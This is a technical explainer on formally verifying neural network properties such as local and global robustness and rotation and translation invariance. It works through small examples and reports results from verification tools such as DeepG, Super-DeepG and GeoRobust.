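# Verifying Rotation Invariance, Translation Invariance and Other Global Properties of Neural Networks

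## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, including inputs that nobody has ever run through it. A test covers only the examples in the test set, but a proof can cover an infinite set, such as all images that differ slightly from one photograph or all images of a given size. Most verification work concerns smaller sets, like the first of these. Rotation invariance requires that turning an image not change the label a network gives it, and translation invariance requires the same for shifting the image. Both are *global* properties when they are required to hold for every possible image.

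### Scores and margins

In the networks that verifiers usually handle, a layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The usual choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier ends with one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is that class's score minus the highest of the other scores, and the prediction cannot change as long as the margin stays positive. Proving that a prediction holds over a set of inputs therefore means proving that the margin is positive over the whole set. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put every property they consider into this form by adding a last layer that computes the required difference and asking whether its minimum over the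 input set is above zero.

A network with two inputs is enough to show most of what matters. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use one whose inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, with two hidden neurons and one output:

z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = z1 + z2

At the input (0.5, 0.5), the hidden values are 1 and 0, so y = 1. On the unit square, x1 + x2 is never negative, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second ReLU outputs 0 where x2 exceeds x1, so y equals x1 + x2 there and 2·x1 elsewhere. The graph of y is therefore two flat pieces that meet along the diagonal x1 = x2. Every ReLU network's graph is made of flat pieces joined in this way, usually many more than two.

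The example becomes a classifier if y is the score of class A and class B has a constant score of 1.5. The classifier then assigns the input (0.5, 0.5) to B, with a margin of 0.5.

### One input and its neighbours

The property that verifiers most often prove is local robustness. For a given input a and a distance ε, it reads:

for every x with ‖x − a‖ ≤ ε, class(x) = class(a).

The double bars stand for a distance between inputs, often the largest change in any single coordinate. With that choice, the ε-ball around a is a square in two dimensions, and for an image it is a box with one dimension per pixel. The input a and its class are fixed before the proof begins, and only the neighbour x varies.

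For a = (0.5, 0.5) in the example, setting ε = 0.2 keeps both coordinates at or below 0.7, so y is at most 1.4 and every input in the ball is classified as B. With ε = 0.3 the property is false, because (0.8, 0.8) lies in the ball and has y = 1.6. An input that breaks a property is called a counterexample, or an adversarial example when the property is local robustness. The threshold is ε = 0.25, which *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls the *maximal safe radius* of this input.

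Local robustness is also the standard property to verify in the field's annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example task consisting of a classifier of handwritten digits, one input image, a value of ε and a time limit.

### Comparing two runs

Now drop the given input. One might require of the whole unit square that nearby inputs never produce very different outputs:

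for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, |y(x) − y(x′)| ≤ δ.

Both inputs now range over the entire domain. The example network satisfies this for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. Its output on the square is x1 + max(x1, x2), and neither term can move by more than 0.1. For δ = 0.15 the property fails, since (0.5, 0.5) gives 1.0 and (0.6, 0.6) gives 1.2. (This is only one of several competing wordings of global robustness; others constrain the predicted class and not the scores.)

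An output of 1.2 at (0.6, 0.6) is not wrong by itself. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, identify this as the difference from local robustness. Local robustness has a given reference point, so the correct class is known in advance and running the network once is enough to judge a suspect input. Without a reference point, a counterexample is a pair of inputs, neither of which is a counterexample by itself.

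Computer security faced the same difficulty earlier. The rule that a program must never write to the network after reading a file is an ordinary property, because a single execution can violate it. The rule that secret data must not influence what the public sees is not, because showing a violation takes two executions with the same public inputs but different public outputs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such requirements their name. It defines an ordinary property as a set of allowed executions and a hyperproperty as a set of sets of executions, where each set represents a system that the policy permits. The definition also covers a limit on the mean response time over all executions, which no small group of executions could refute.

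Two-safety properties are the hyperproperties whose every violation shows up in at most two finite executions. A run of a neural network depends only on its input, so a violation consists of two inputs and their outputs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) treats global robustness as a two-safety property. It does the same for a fairness condition under which two people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as age, but hardly at all otherwise, must receive the same decision.

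Self-composition is a standard construction that lets ordinary verifiers check two-safety properties. It places two copies of the network side by side, each with its own inputs, and treats them as one larger network. A pair of inputs to the original network is a single input to the larger one, so a claim about pairs of runs becomes a claim about single runs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this reduction works for any fixed number of executions. Boetius and Leue adapt it to neural networks by adding two small hand-built networks. The one in front generates exactly the pairs to be compared, and the one behind has a non-negative output exactly when the pair satisfies the property. Doubling the example network gives it four inputs and four hidden ReLUs, and this added size is one reason why global proofs take more computation.

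Tools have been slow to support properties that involve several applications of the same network. Until 2026, the competition's standard file format could not express them. Ladner and colleagues report that the format's second version, released that year, can declare more than one network.

### How a verifier reaches its answer

A verifier receives a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A *sound* verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. Soundness is essential, so the competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce the counterexample, which the organisers then run through the network. Most verifiers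 reason about exact real numbers but computers round, so an input very close to the boundary may pass or fail this check depending on how the software does its arithmetic.

**Bound propagation** is the fast method. It pushes a range of values through the network, layer by layer. For the example on the unit square:

- x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2] and x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1];
- after the ReLUs, z1 lies in [0, 2] and z2 in [0, 1];
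- the output y therefore lies in [0, 3].

The result is sound, since no input gives a value outside [0, 3], but it is loose because the true maximum is 2. Reaching 3 would require both z1 = 2, which needs x1 = x2 = 1, and z2 = 1, which needs x2 = 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, so it does not account for these conflicting requirements on x2.

The difficulty comes from the second neuron, which is *unstable* because its input can be negative or positive over the square. The first neuron is stable because its input never falls below zero. A stable ReLU is a linear function (or the constant zero).

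**Mixed-integer programming** represents the unstable neuron exactly. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, spend one yes/no variable on each unstable ReLU and none on the stable ones. If the input s of a neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output z must satisfy

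z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·b, z ≤ s − l·(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1.

Setting b = 0 forces z to be 0, and setting b = 1 forces z to equal s. In the example, s = x1 − x2, l = −1 and u = 1, and a solver that maximises y under these constraints finds the true maximum, 2. The method is sound and complete. Tjeng and colleagues applied it to networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of them stable over the small regions being checked. For one classifier of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none.

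Such programs are hard to solve because of their whole-number variables. A common compromise is to let b take any value between 0 and 1. As Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, the constraints then confine the neuron to a triangle, where z can lie anywhere between the ReLU curve and the straight line that joins its two ends. In the example that line is z2 = (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and the upper bound on y is 2.5, which is better than 3 but still too high. If the aim is to prove that y never exceeds 2.2, the relaxed problem has an apparent violation at (1, 1), with z2 = 0.5 and y = 2.5. The actual network outputs 2 at that point, so this is a *spurious counterexample*, a violation that exists only in the approximation. A verifier that relies on such bounds alone has to return "unknown" here, although the property is true.

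**Branch and bound** resolves cases like this one. The verifier splits the unstable neuron into its two phases and bounds each separately. Where x1 ≤ x2, z2 is 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2. Where x1 ≥ x2, z2 is x1 − x2 and y = 2·x1, which is also at most 2. Both bounds are below 2.2, which completes the proof. The local robustness claim at ε = 0.2 also requires a split. Intervals bound the score of class A by 1.8 and the triangle relaxation bounds it by 1.6, both above class B's 1.5. One split lowers the bound to the true maximum of 1.4.

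In general, the verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. It discards a subproblem once the bounds prove the property there, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and otherwise splits again. It can split the input region instead of the neurons, which is reasonable with two inputs but impractical with thousands of pixels. Much of Bunel and colleagues' contribution is a fast rule for choosing which ReLU to split. Once every unstable neuron has a definite phase, the network is linear on the remaining piece and the bounds there can be exact, so the procedure must end. With N unstable neurons, it may have to check up to 2^N pieces first.

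The tool that won the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It can take impractically long even on a small network. Liao and colleagues ran it on a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, at ε = 0.026. It proved local robustness for 33% of the images with a limit of 10 seconds each, and for 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Only about a tenth of the images were misclassified or had adversarial examples that attacks had found, so about half remained undecided even with the longer limit.

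### Flips, turns and orbits

We can use transformations, as well as distance, to say which inputs ought to be treated alike. For example, if the brightness values of a four-pixel image, written row by row, are (a, b / c, d), a left-right flip changes them to (b, a / d, c), and a clockwise quarter-turn changes them to (c, a / d, b).

Two quarter-turns make a half-turn, three undo a single quarter-turn, and four leave the image unchanged. A *group* of transformations is a collection that contains the transformation that does nothing, the result of performing any two members in succession, and, for each member, a transformation that undoes it. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Adding the flip gives a group of eight, because the flip followed by any of the three nonzero rotations is a new transformation.

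The *orbit* of an image is the set of all images that the group's transformations can produce from it, and every image belongs to exactly one orbit. Under quarter-turns, an image with one bright pixel in a corner has an orbit of four images, one for each corner. If two diagonally opposite corner pixels are bright, the orbit has two images. The orbit of a uniformly grey image contains only that image.

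A function is *invariant* under a group of transformations if applying any of them to the input leaves the output unchanged. For example, an image's total brightness is invariant under flips and rotations. A function is *equivariant* if transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. Making a photographic negative is equivariant because rotating the image before or after making the negative gives the same result. A classifier that names the object in a picture should be invariant to rotation, while a network that traces the object's outline should be equivariant, because the outline should rotate with the object.

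A classifier can be invariant in its scores or, less strictly, only in its predicted class. If x1 and x2 are two pixels side by side, a flip swaps them, and the two-input network has neither kind of invariance to that flip. The image (0.8, 0.2) gives y = 1.6 and class A, while its mirror image (0.2, 0.8) gives y = 1.0 and class B. Showing the failure requires comparing both runs, so invariance is a two-safety property.

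Flips and quarter-turns are unusually convenient because they only move pixel values around. A ten-degree turn sends pixels to positions between grid points, so the software must compute new brightness values by blending neighbouring ones.

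## Certifying one image against rotation and translation

To find the brightness of each pixel in a rotated image, software rotates the pixel's position back to a point in the original. *Bilinear interpolation* then averages the four pixels around that point, giving more weight to closer ones. If neighbouring pixels are one unit apart, a pixel at horizontal distance dx and vertical distance dy from the point gets the weight (1 − dx)(1 − dy). Points that fall outside the original get a fill value, usually black.

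Consider an image that is black (brightness 0) except for one white pixel (brightness 1), one step to the right of the centre. After a turn by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the brightness at that same position is

p(θ) = cos θ · (1 − sin θ).

This value is 1 before the rotation, 0.81 at 10 degrees, 0.21 at 45 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. Every other pixel has its own formula in the same θ. A 28-by-28 image has 784 brightness values, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space, but its rotated versions form only a curve in that space. Translation has two parameters, one for each direction, so the translated versions form a surface.

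An epsilon-ball is a poor way to enclose such a curve. To include the ten-degree version of the white dot, the ball around the original image needs ε of at least 0.19, nearly twice the 0.1 at which Tjeng and colleagues verified their digit classifier. A ball that size also includes every image in which each of the 784 pixels has independently become lighter or darker by up to 0.19. Pixels far from the centre can require an even larger ε because they move further. A five-degree turn moves a point 14 pixels from the centre by 1.2 pixels, which at a sharp edge is enough to change a pixel from white to black. A ball that allows for this has ε = 1 and contains every possible image. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that verifiers built for epsilon-balls cannot simply be reused, because a ball large enough to contain the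 transformed images gives bounds too loose to prove anything.

In 2018, Kouvaros and Lomuscio introduced robustness to affine transformations, such as rotation, translation, scaling and shearing, as a target for verification. An early method computed a separate interval for each pixel, containing every brightness it takes over the range of angles. This is tighter than a ball, since a pixel in a uniform region gets a narrow interval. But the intervals do not capture that all the pixels rotate together, so the verifier must also consider images in which one pixel has its brightness after a ten-degree rotation while its neighbour still has its original brightness.

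### How DeepG bounds a rotating image

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tool called DeepG that bounds each pixel's brightness as a function of the rotation angle. For each pixel, it finds one straight line below the brightness curve and one above it. The paper works through the lower line for one pixel of a handwritten digit as the rotation φ goes from 0 to 45 degrees (0 to 0.785 radians, the unit used below).

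DeepG first samples the angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, where the pixel's brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program (a mixed-integer program without the whole-number variables) then finds the line that stays at or below all five samples and is as close to them as possible on average. This line is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the first and last samples.

This line is not yet sound, because the curve may dip below it at an angle that DeepG did not sample. The next step is to bound the deepest dip. Let f(φ) be the height of the line minus the brightness of the pixel, so that f is positive wherever the line is too high. If K is a Lipschitz constant for f, meaning that f changes by at most K times the change in φ, then on an interval of width w

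f(φ) ≤ f(midpoint) + K·w/2.

DeepG obtains K by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of the interpolation formula. It keeps splitting the interval with the highest bound until that bound is within a chosen tolerance of the largest value of f found so far. This is branch and bound again, but over an angle rather than a network's neurons. In the example, the procedure returns 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10. The resulting line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, lies below the true brightness at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees. The upper line comes from the same procedure with the signs reversed.

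Together, the lines for all the pixels describe a region that contains every rotated version of the image. DeepG passes this region to DeepPoly, a verifier that uses bound propagation. If DeepPoly proves a positive margin there, the network gives the same class at every angle in the range. A failed proof does not show that some rotation changes the class, because the region also contains images that are not rotations of the original. A wide range of angles makes the region loose, so DeepG cuts the range into pieces and needs a proof for each.

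On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images against all rotations between −30 and 30 degrees. Intervals certified 7.1% with about the same running time. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77.0% and intervals certified none. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, DeepG certified 87.8% for rotations of up to ten degrees either way, and intervals certified 28.4%. These percentages exclude images that the network misclassified in their original form. The CIFAR-10 network classified 71.2% of images correctly, so DeepG certified about 63% of all the images.

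Training had a large effect on these rates. Balunović and colleagues trained the same digit network in several ways and tested each version on shifts of up to two pixels:

| Training | Images broken by random shifts | Images certified by DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| With randomly shifted copies | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| With shifted copies and adversarial noise | 1.0% | 77.0% |

In the second row, about half of the images have neither a known counterexample nor a certificate. Many of them may well be robust but uncertified because the bounds are loose. Training on adversarial noise narrows this gap because the extra images in DeepG's region differ from true rotations by what is effectively pixel noise.

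Verifying the network took much longer than computing the bounds on the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons and rotations of at most two degrees, computing the bounds took about 25 seconds and verification with DeepPoly took another 528 seconds per image. DeepPoly certified 91.1% of the images.

### Better bounds or smaller pieces

A pixel's brightness may fall and rise again as the edge of a shape passes over it, and a single straight line approximates such a curve poorly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two lines on each side. The lower bound at any angle is the higher of two lines below the curve, and the upper bound is the lower of two lines above it. The fitting and the Lipschitz correction follow DeepG. The verifier, VENUS, is a complete tool based on mixed-integer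 programming and can use all four lines at once.

The extra lines help most when the range of angles is not split into smaller ranges. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, with 50 images, rotations of up to ten degrees and a limit of 30 minutes per image, VENUS verified 20% of the images with single lines and 48% with pairs of lines. The average time also fell from 1,447 seconds to 1,044 because the tighter region made the verification problem easier to solve.

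When the range was cut into pieces, pairs of lines lost most of their advantage over single lines. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, the certified rate was 87.8% with DeepG, 90.8% with VENUS and single lines, and 92.9% with VENUS and pairs. For a combination of small rotations and shears on CIFAR-10, the corresponding rates were 54.2%, 65.0% and 66.0%. Batten and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gain over DeepG comes from the verifier. They still preferred not to cut the range, because each piece requires a new set of bounds and another run of a computationally intensive verifier.

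*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, April 2026) takes the opposite approach with Super-DeepG. The method keeps DeepG's single lines but needs so little computation for each that a user can work with many small pieces. Two changes account for most of the reduction in computation.

Super-DeepG's first change is to replace the linear program with a formula. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, since a line that touched none could move up and fit better. Super-DeepG therefore computes the best slope for a line through each sample and keeps the best of these lines. The second change is to the Lipschitz correction. DeepG splits one interval after another, and each split depends on the previous result. Super-DeepG divides the range into a fixed grid, fine enough to guarantee the same precision, and evaluates the whole grid in one pass. Both calculations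 can run for all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor.

Cohen and colleagues compared the methods on rotations between −30 and 30 degrees, using the first 100 MNIST test images. The network classified 98 of these correctly, so 98 is the highest possible score.

| Method | Width of each piece | Images certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48.4 |
| Two-line bounds (Batten and colleagues) | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
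| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 1.1 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.4 |

At six degrees, the two-line bounds are the most precise. At one degree, most pixel curves are nearly straight, so single lines are enough to certify every image that the network classifies correctly. The times are hard to compare directly because Super-DeepG ran on a GPU and DeepG on a 20-core CPU, where it was also slower than in its original publication. Part of the 526-fold speedup in the last two rows therefore comes from the difference in hardware, although DeepG's step-by-step design also kept it from using a GPU well. The two-line figures come from Batten and colleagues' paper because Cohen and colleagues could not run that code.

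Of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network classified 74 correctly, and both tools certified 65 for rotations of up to ten degrees either way. DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.6. For MNIST digits shifted by up to one pixel in each direction, both certified 98 of the 99 correctly classified images, with DeepG taking 461 seconds and Super-DeepG 1.3. Super-DeepG could also handle TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, which DeepG and the two-line method could not. On a network with 59% accuracy and no special training for rotation, it certified 18% of the images for rotations of up to five degrees. This took 3.7 seconds per image, with the range of angles split into 500 pieces, each 0.02 degrees wide.

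However, small pieces do not make up for loose bounds. Cohen and colleagues also tested FGV, a very fast tool that uses intervals. On their CIFAR-10 network, its certified rate stopped rising at 23%, even with ten million pieces per image and 443 seconds of computation. But on networks trained specifically to suit FGV's intervals, FGV and Super-DeepG both certified about 63%.

A month after Super-DeepG, Durand and colleagues published a faster version of the two-line method. On a laptop, it cut the average time for MNIST rotations from 88 seconds to 7 for a range of five degrees, and from 90 seconds to 36 for 20 degrees. They mainly wanted to extend the method from flat rotations to movements of the camera in front of a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway. Rolling the camera around its viewing axis only rotates the picture, but when the camera swings sideways, the perspective also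 changes and the brightness curves bend more sharply.

Certified rates fell quickly as these sideways swings grew. On MNIST, 76% of images had a certificate for swings of up to one degree, 25% for five degrees and none for ten. For a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, trained without regard to robustness, only 1% of test images had a certificate for one-degree rotations. The certified rate also depended on what filled the gap at the edge of the picture. On CIFAR-10, with swings of up to 2.5 degrees, it was 34% with black and 42% with copies of the border pixels.

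### Running the network and leaving it closed

All these methods need access to the network's weights, and the computation they require grows with the network's size. Since a rotation has only one parameter, one can also try to certify an image using only the network's outputs on rotated copies of it.

In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) certified images exhaustively with a tool called VeriVis. It rotates an image by giving each pixel the value of the nearest pixel in the original, a cruder rule than bilinear interpolation. As the angle grows, the point in the original from which a pixel takes its value moves along a circle, but the nearest pixel changes only when that point crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. The rotated image stays the same until the point for some pixel crosses such a line. A range of angles therefore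 produces a finite number of distinct images, and running the network on all of them gives a complete proof for that range.

The number of angles to check is finite but large, and grows at most with the square of the number of pixels. For rotations between −2 and 2 degrees, VeriVis checks up to 95,496 angles for a 224-by-224 image and up to 225,552 for a 299-by-299 image. Checking one image against rotation on VGG-19, a large image classifier of the time, took 715 seconds on average. Pei and colleagues also tested commercial image-recognition services, but left out rotation because of network delays and the price of $0.001 per query, at which a single image could have cost about $95.

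For rotation, VeriVis was more useful for finding failures than for proving there were none. On ten test images, the six classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changed their answer at an average of 8,783 to 45,643 angles per image. Reflection is much easier to check because each image has only three reflected versions. MobileNet, a compact classifier, passed the reflection test on 32.8% of 100,000 images, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 70.7%.

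The enumeration relies on nearest-pixel rounding. Under bilinear interpolation, brightness changes continuously with the angle, so there is no finite list of images to work through, as Balunović and colleagues point out. Combining transformations also takes a lot of computation, because VeriVis has to check every pairing of their parameter values.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeoRobust, a tool that searches selectively for the combination of rotation angle, horizontal shift, vertical shift and scale that makes the margin smallest. The possible combinations form a four-dimensional box. GeoRobust runs the network on the image transformed by the values at the centre of the box, divides the box into thirds, and keeps dividing the parts that have a low margin or are still large and unexplored. A search with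 all four parameters took 4.5 seconds per image on ResNet50, a common ImageNet classifier. The size of the network affects the search only by changing how long each run takes.

Wang and colleagues applied GeoRobust to 18 ImageNet classifiers, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. ResNet50 classified 78.4% of the original images correctly, and 54.0% under the worst transformation that the search found. GeoRobust counted 31.1% as verified. The best of the 18, a large vision transformer called BEiT, scored 85.6%, 65.6% and 58.2% on the same three measures.

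"Verified" is a weaker claim for GeoRobust than for DeepG. To conclude that the margin stays positive between the tested points, GeoRobust needs a limit on how fast the margin can change. DeepG derives such a limit for a pixel's brightness from the interpolation formula. GeoRobust uses the steepest slope measured between tested points, and the true function may be steeper somewhere else. GeoRobust could therefore miss a narrow dip in the margin, so it is not a sound verifier in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues prove that the search eventually finds the worst case if the network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the number of steps depends on that constant, which is unknown. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to ten degrees, GeoRobust's verified rate of 74.8% was identical to the result of a dense grid search. This agreement is encouraging, but it is not a proof, because a grid can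 also miss a narrow dip.

H²V, a more recent tool for large networks, has the same weakness, as Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) acknowledge in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*. It reduces several transformation parameters to one by running a space-filling curve through the box of parameter values, then searches along the curve. They state conditions under which the answer is provably sound, and found no wrong answers on a large set of benchmarks even outside those conditions. H²V works on ImageNet networks as large as ResNet152 and on vision transformers.

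### What a certificate covers

Suppose that Super-DeepG succeeds on an MNIST image a. The result is a theorem of this form:

for every θ in [−30°, 30°], class(rotate(a, θ)) = class(a).

This is still local robustness, because a is one particular image, but the neighbourhood is a stretch of curve instead of a ball. The theorem does not cover rotations outside the certified range, such as 31 degrees. It also depends on how the software rotates the image. A VeriVis proof for nearest-pixel rounding does not apply to bilinear interpolation, and a proof that assumes black corners does not apply when the corners are filled in some other way.

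A certified rate of 98% on 100 test images means that the tool has proved 98 such theorems, one for each certified image. A new digit has no certificate until the tool runs on it. The rate may be a fair estimate of how often the tool would succeed on similar digits, but that is a statistical inference and not part of the proofs.

Pei and colleagues drew this distinction in 2017. They call a model *locally safe* for an input if the required property holds under every allowed transformation of that input, and *globally safe* if it is locally safe for all inputs. Every certificate described above is local. In a global proof, the brightness of each pixel is unknown as well as the angle, so a pixel no longer has a single curve that DeepG's lines can enclose.

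## Why local robustness is not enough, and why it cannot simply be required everywhere

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, argue against building a global guarantee from local ones by certifying enough neighbourhoods to cover every possible image. They say that this would take far too many neighbourhoods, that each check takes time, and that robustness in the neighbourhoods already checked implies nothing about the rest.

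### Counting the neighbourhoods

With ε = 0.1, the ball around a 28-by-28 image is a cube 0.2 wide in each of its 784 dimensions. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so covering the range of one pixel takes five cubes, covering two pixels takes 25, and covering the whole image space takes 5^784, or about 10^548. No arrangement could use fewer, because each cube fills only 1/5^784 of the volume. Certificates for all 70,000 MNIST images would cover less than one part in 10^543 of the space. Most of the rest is noise, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that there is generally no formal description of the meaningful images.

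The two-input network from earlier shows how little a robustness certificate at one point implies about other points. The network assigns class B to everything within 0.2 of (0.5, 0.5). It also predicts B at (0.74, 0.5), just outside that ball, but a change of little more than 0.01 there can switch the prediction to A.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, add that the right ε differs from input to input. We expect a large ε deep inside a class, but even a tiny one may be acceptable near the border between two classes. Anyone who certifies inputs one at a time therefore has to decide how large an ε each input needs to pass. The paper's checks on five inputs to a 300-ReLU network for aircraft collision avoidance took between 5 seconds and more than ten hours. Some newer tools need less than a second per image, but even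 at a billion checks per second, checking all the cubes would take about 10^539 seconds.

In practice, developers certify a sample of inputs and report a percentage. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, accept such a figure as useful if later inputs follow the same distribution as the test set. In malware detection they often do not. The data shift over time, and an attacker can choose an unusual starting point where the classifier happens not to be robust. A draft international standard that Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, discuss defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", which is more than a test-set percentage can measure. (Certifying each input on arrival would avoid the dependence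 on a sample, but every prediction would then need its own proof.)

### Ten steps from any image to any other

The alternative is to require robustness at every input in a single statement:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x′).

This looks like the natural extension of local robustness, but over the space of all images only a constant classifier satisfies it. Let a be an image of a 3 and b an image of a 7, with ε = 0.1, and fade one into the other:

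x_k = a + (k/10)·(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, 10.

Each pixel changes by at most 1 over the whole fade, so it changes by at most 0.1 in each step. The condition therefore requires x_0 and x_1 to have the same class, then x_1 and x_2, and so on up to x_10, which is the 7. A ten-step fade like this connects any two images, so the classifier must give every image the same class. Boetius and Leue draw this conclusion for balls of any size.

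A smaller ε only lengthens the chain, to 1,000 steps at ε = 0.001. The limited number of brightness levels in stored images doesn't help either. With 256 levels, a chain that changes each pixel by at most one level per step still connects any two images in at most 255 steps. If ε is smaller than one level, no image has any neighbours, so every network satisfies the condition trivially.

A working classifier has to change its answer somewhere along the fade from 3 to 7. The images in the middle are faint overlays of both digits, so a change there is not a fault. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, observe that every non-degenerate classifier has inputs arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. They also prove that two locally robust inputs with different classes must lie more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between them would lie within ε of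 both and would need both classes. Clear images of a 3 and a 7 usually differ by much more than 0.2 in at least one pixel, so a network can be robust at both, though not at every point between them.

The chain works only if the domain has no gaps. If one input is a category, such as a person's gender, small steps cannot lead from one value to another. Athavale and colleagues describe two fairness verifiers that use such gaps by comparing only inputs within the same category. Within each category, however, the classifier must still be constant, so continuous inputs such as pixels cannot affect the class. The chain also requires that each pixel can change separately. Quarter-turns, for example, lead from an image only to its rotated copies.

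### Limiting how far the scores move

Researchers have weakened the requirement in several ways, each of which lets the class change somewhere along the chain. In the table, conf(x) is the probability the network assigns to its prediction.

| Condition | What must hold for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε |
|---|---|
| Bounded change | each class score differs by at most δ between x and x′ |
| Minimum margin | if margin(x) ≥ δ, then class(x′) = class(x) |
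| Confidence, asymmetric | if conf(x) > τ, then class(x′) = class(x) |
| Confidence, symmetric | if conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then class(x′) = class(x) |
| Abstention | class(x′) = class(x), or the classifier abstains on x or x′ |
| Lipschitz | each score differs by at most K·‖x − x′‖ (for every pair, at any distance) |

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, already used the bound on the scores to define "global adversarial robustness", a condition on all inputs at once. Katz and colleagues chose this bound because it requires nearby inputs to have similar classifications, but not identical ones. At the boundary between 3s and 7s, the score for 3 can fall gradually while the score for 7 rises past it.

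If a chain of ten steps leads from any image to any other and each step changes a score by at most δ, no score can vary by more than 10δ over the whole input space. The two-input network reaches this limit. For ε = 0.1, each step changes its score by at most 0.2, and the score rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 2 at (1, 1).

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen criticise the bound on score changes because it does not express the property wanted from a classifier, that the class stays the same. An input with a margin of 0.05 can change class even if no score moves by more than 0.2. Conversely, if all scores rise together by a large amount, the network violates the bound but no prediction changes. A bound of δ still guarantees that every input with a margin above 2δ keeps its class, because the top score falls by at most δ and its rivals rise by at most δ.

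The criticism is weaker when the output is a quantity rather than a class. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang et al., 2026) still uses the bounded-change condition, for one output at a time. Its example is adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should not lead to drastically different control actions.

A Lipschitz condition limits the change in a score to K times the distance between the inputs, so it implies a bounded-change condition for every ε, with δ = K·ε. The two-input network has K = 2. Bounded change at ε = 0.1 would allow a score to jump by the full δ between two almost identical inputs, which the Lipschitz condition rules out. However, K must be large enough for the part of the input space where the scores change fastest, even if no realistic image lies near it. Boetius and Leue note that many kinds of network satisfy the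 condition for some K, so what matters is how small K is.

In security, guarding against small changes to every feature is often the wrong goal. A spammer, for example, can easily set some features of an account to any value but can hardly alter others. Chen and colleagues therefore define *stability*, which requires that if two inputs differ only in one chosen feature, by any amount, their scores differ by at most a constant c. This is a Lipschitz condition where distance is the number of changed features. Another of their properties, *monotonicity*, restricts only the direction in which the score can change. For example, if a web page runs more background processes and everything else is equal, a detector of hidden cryptocurrency mining must not rate it as less suspicious.

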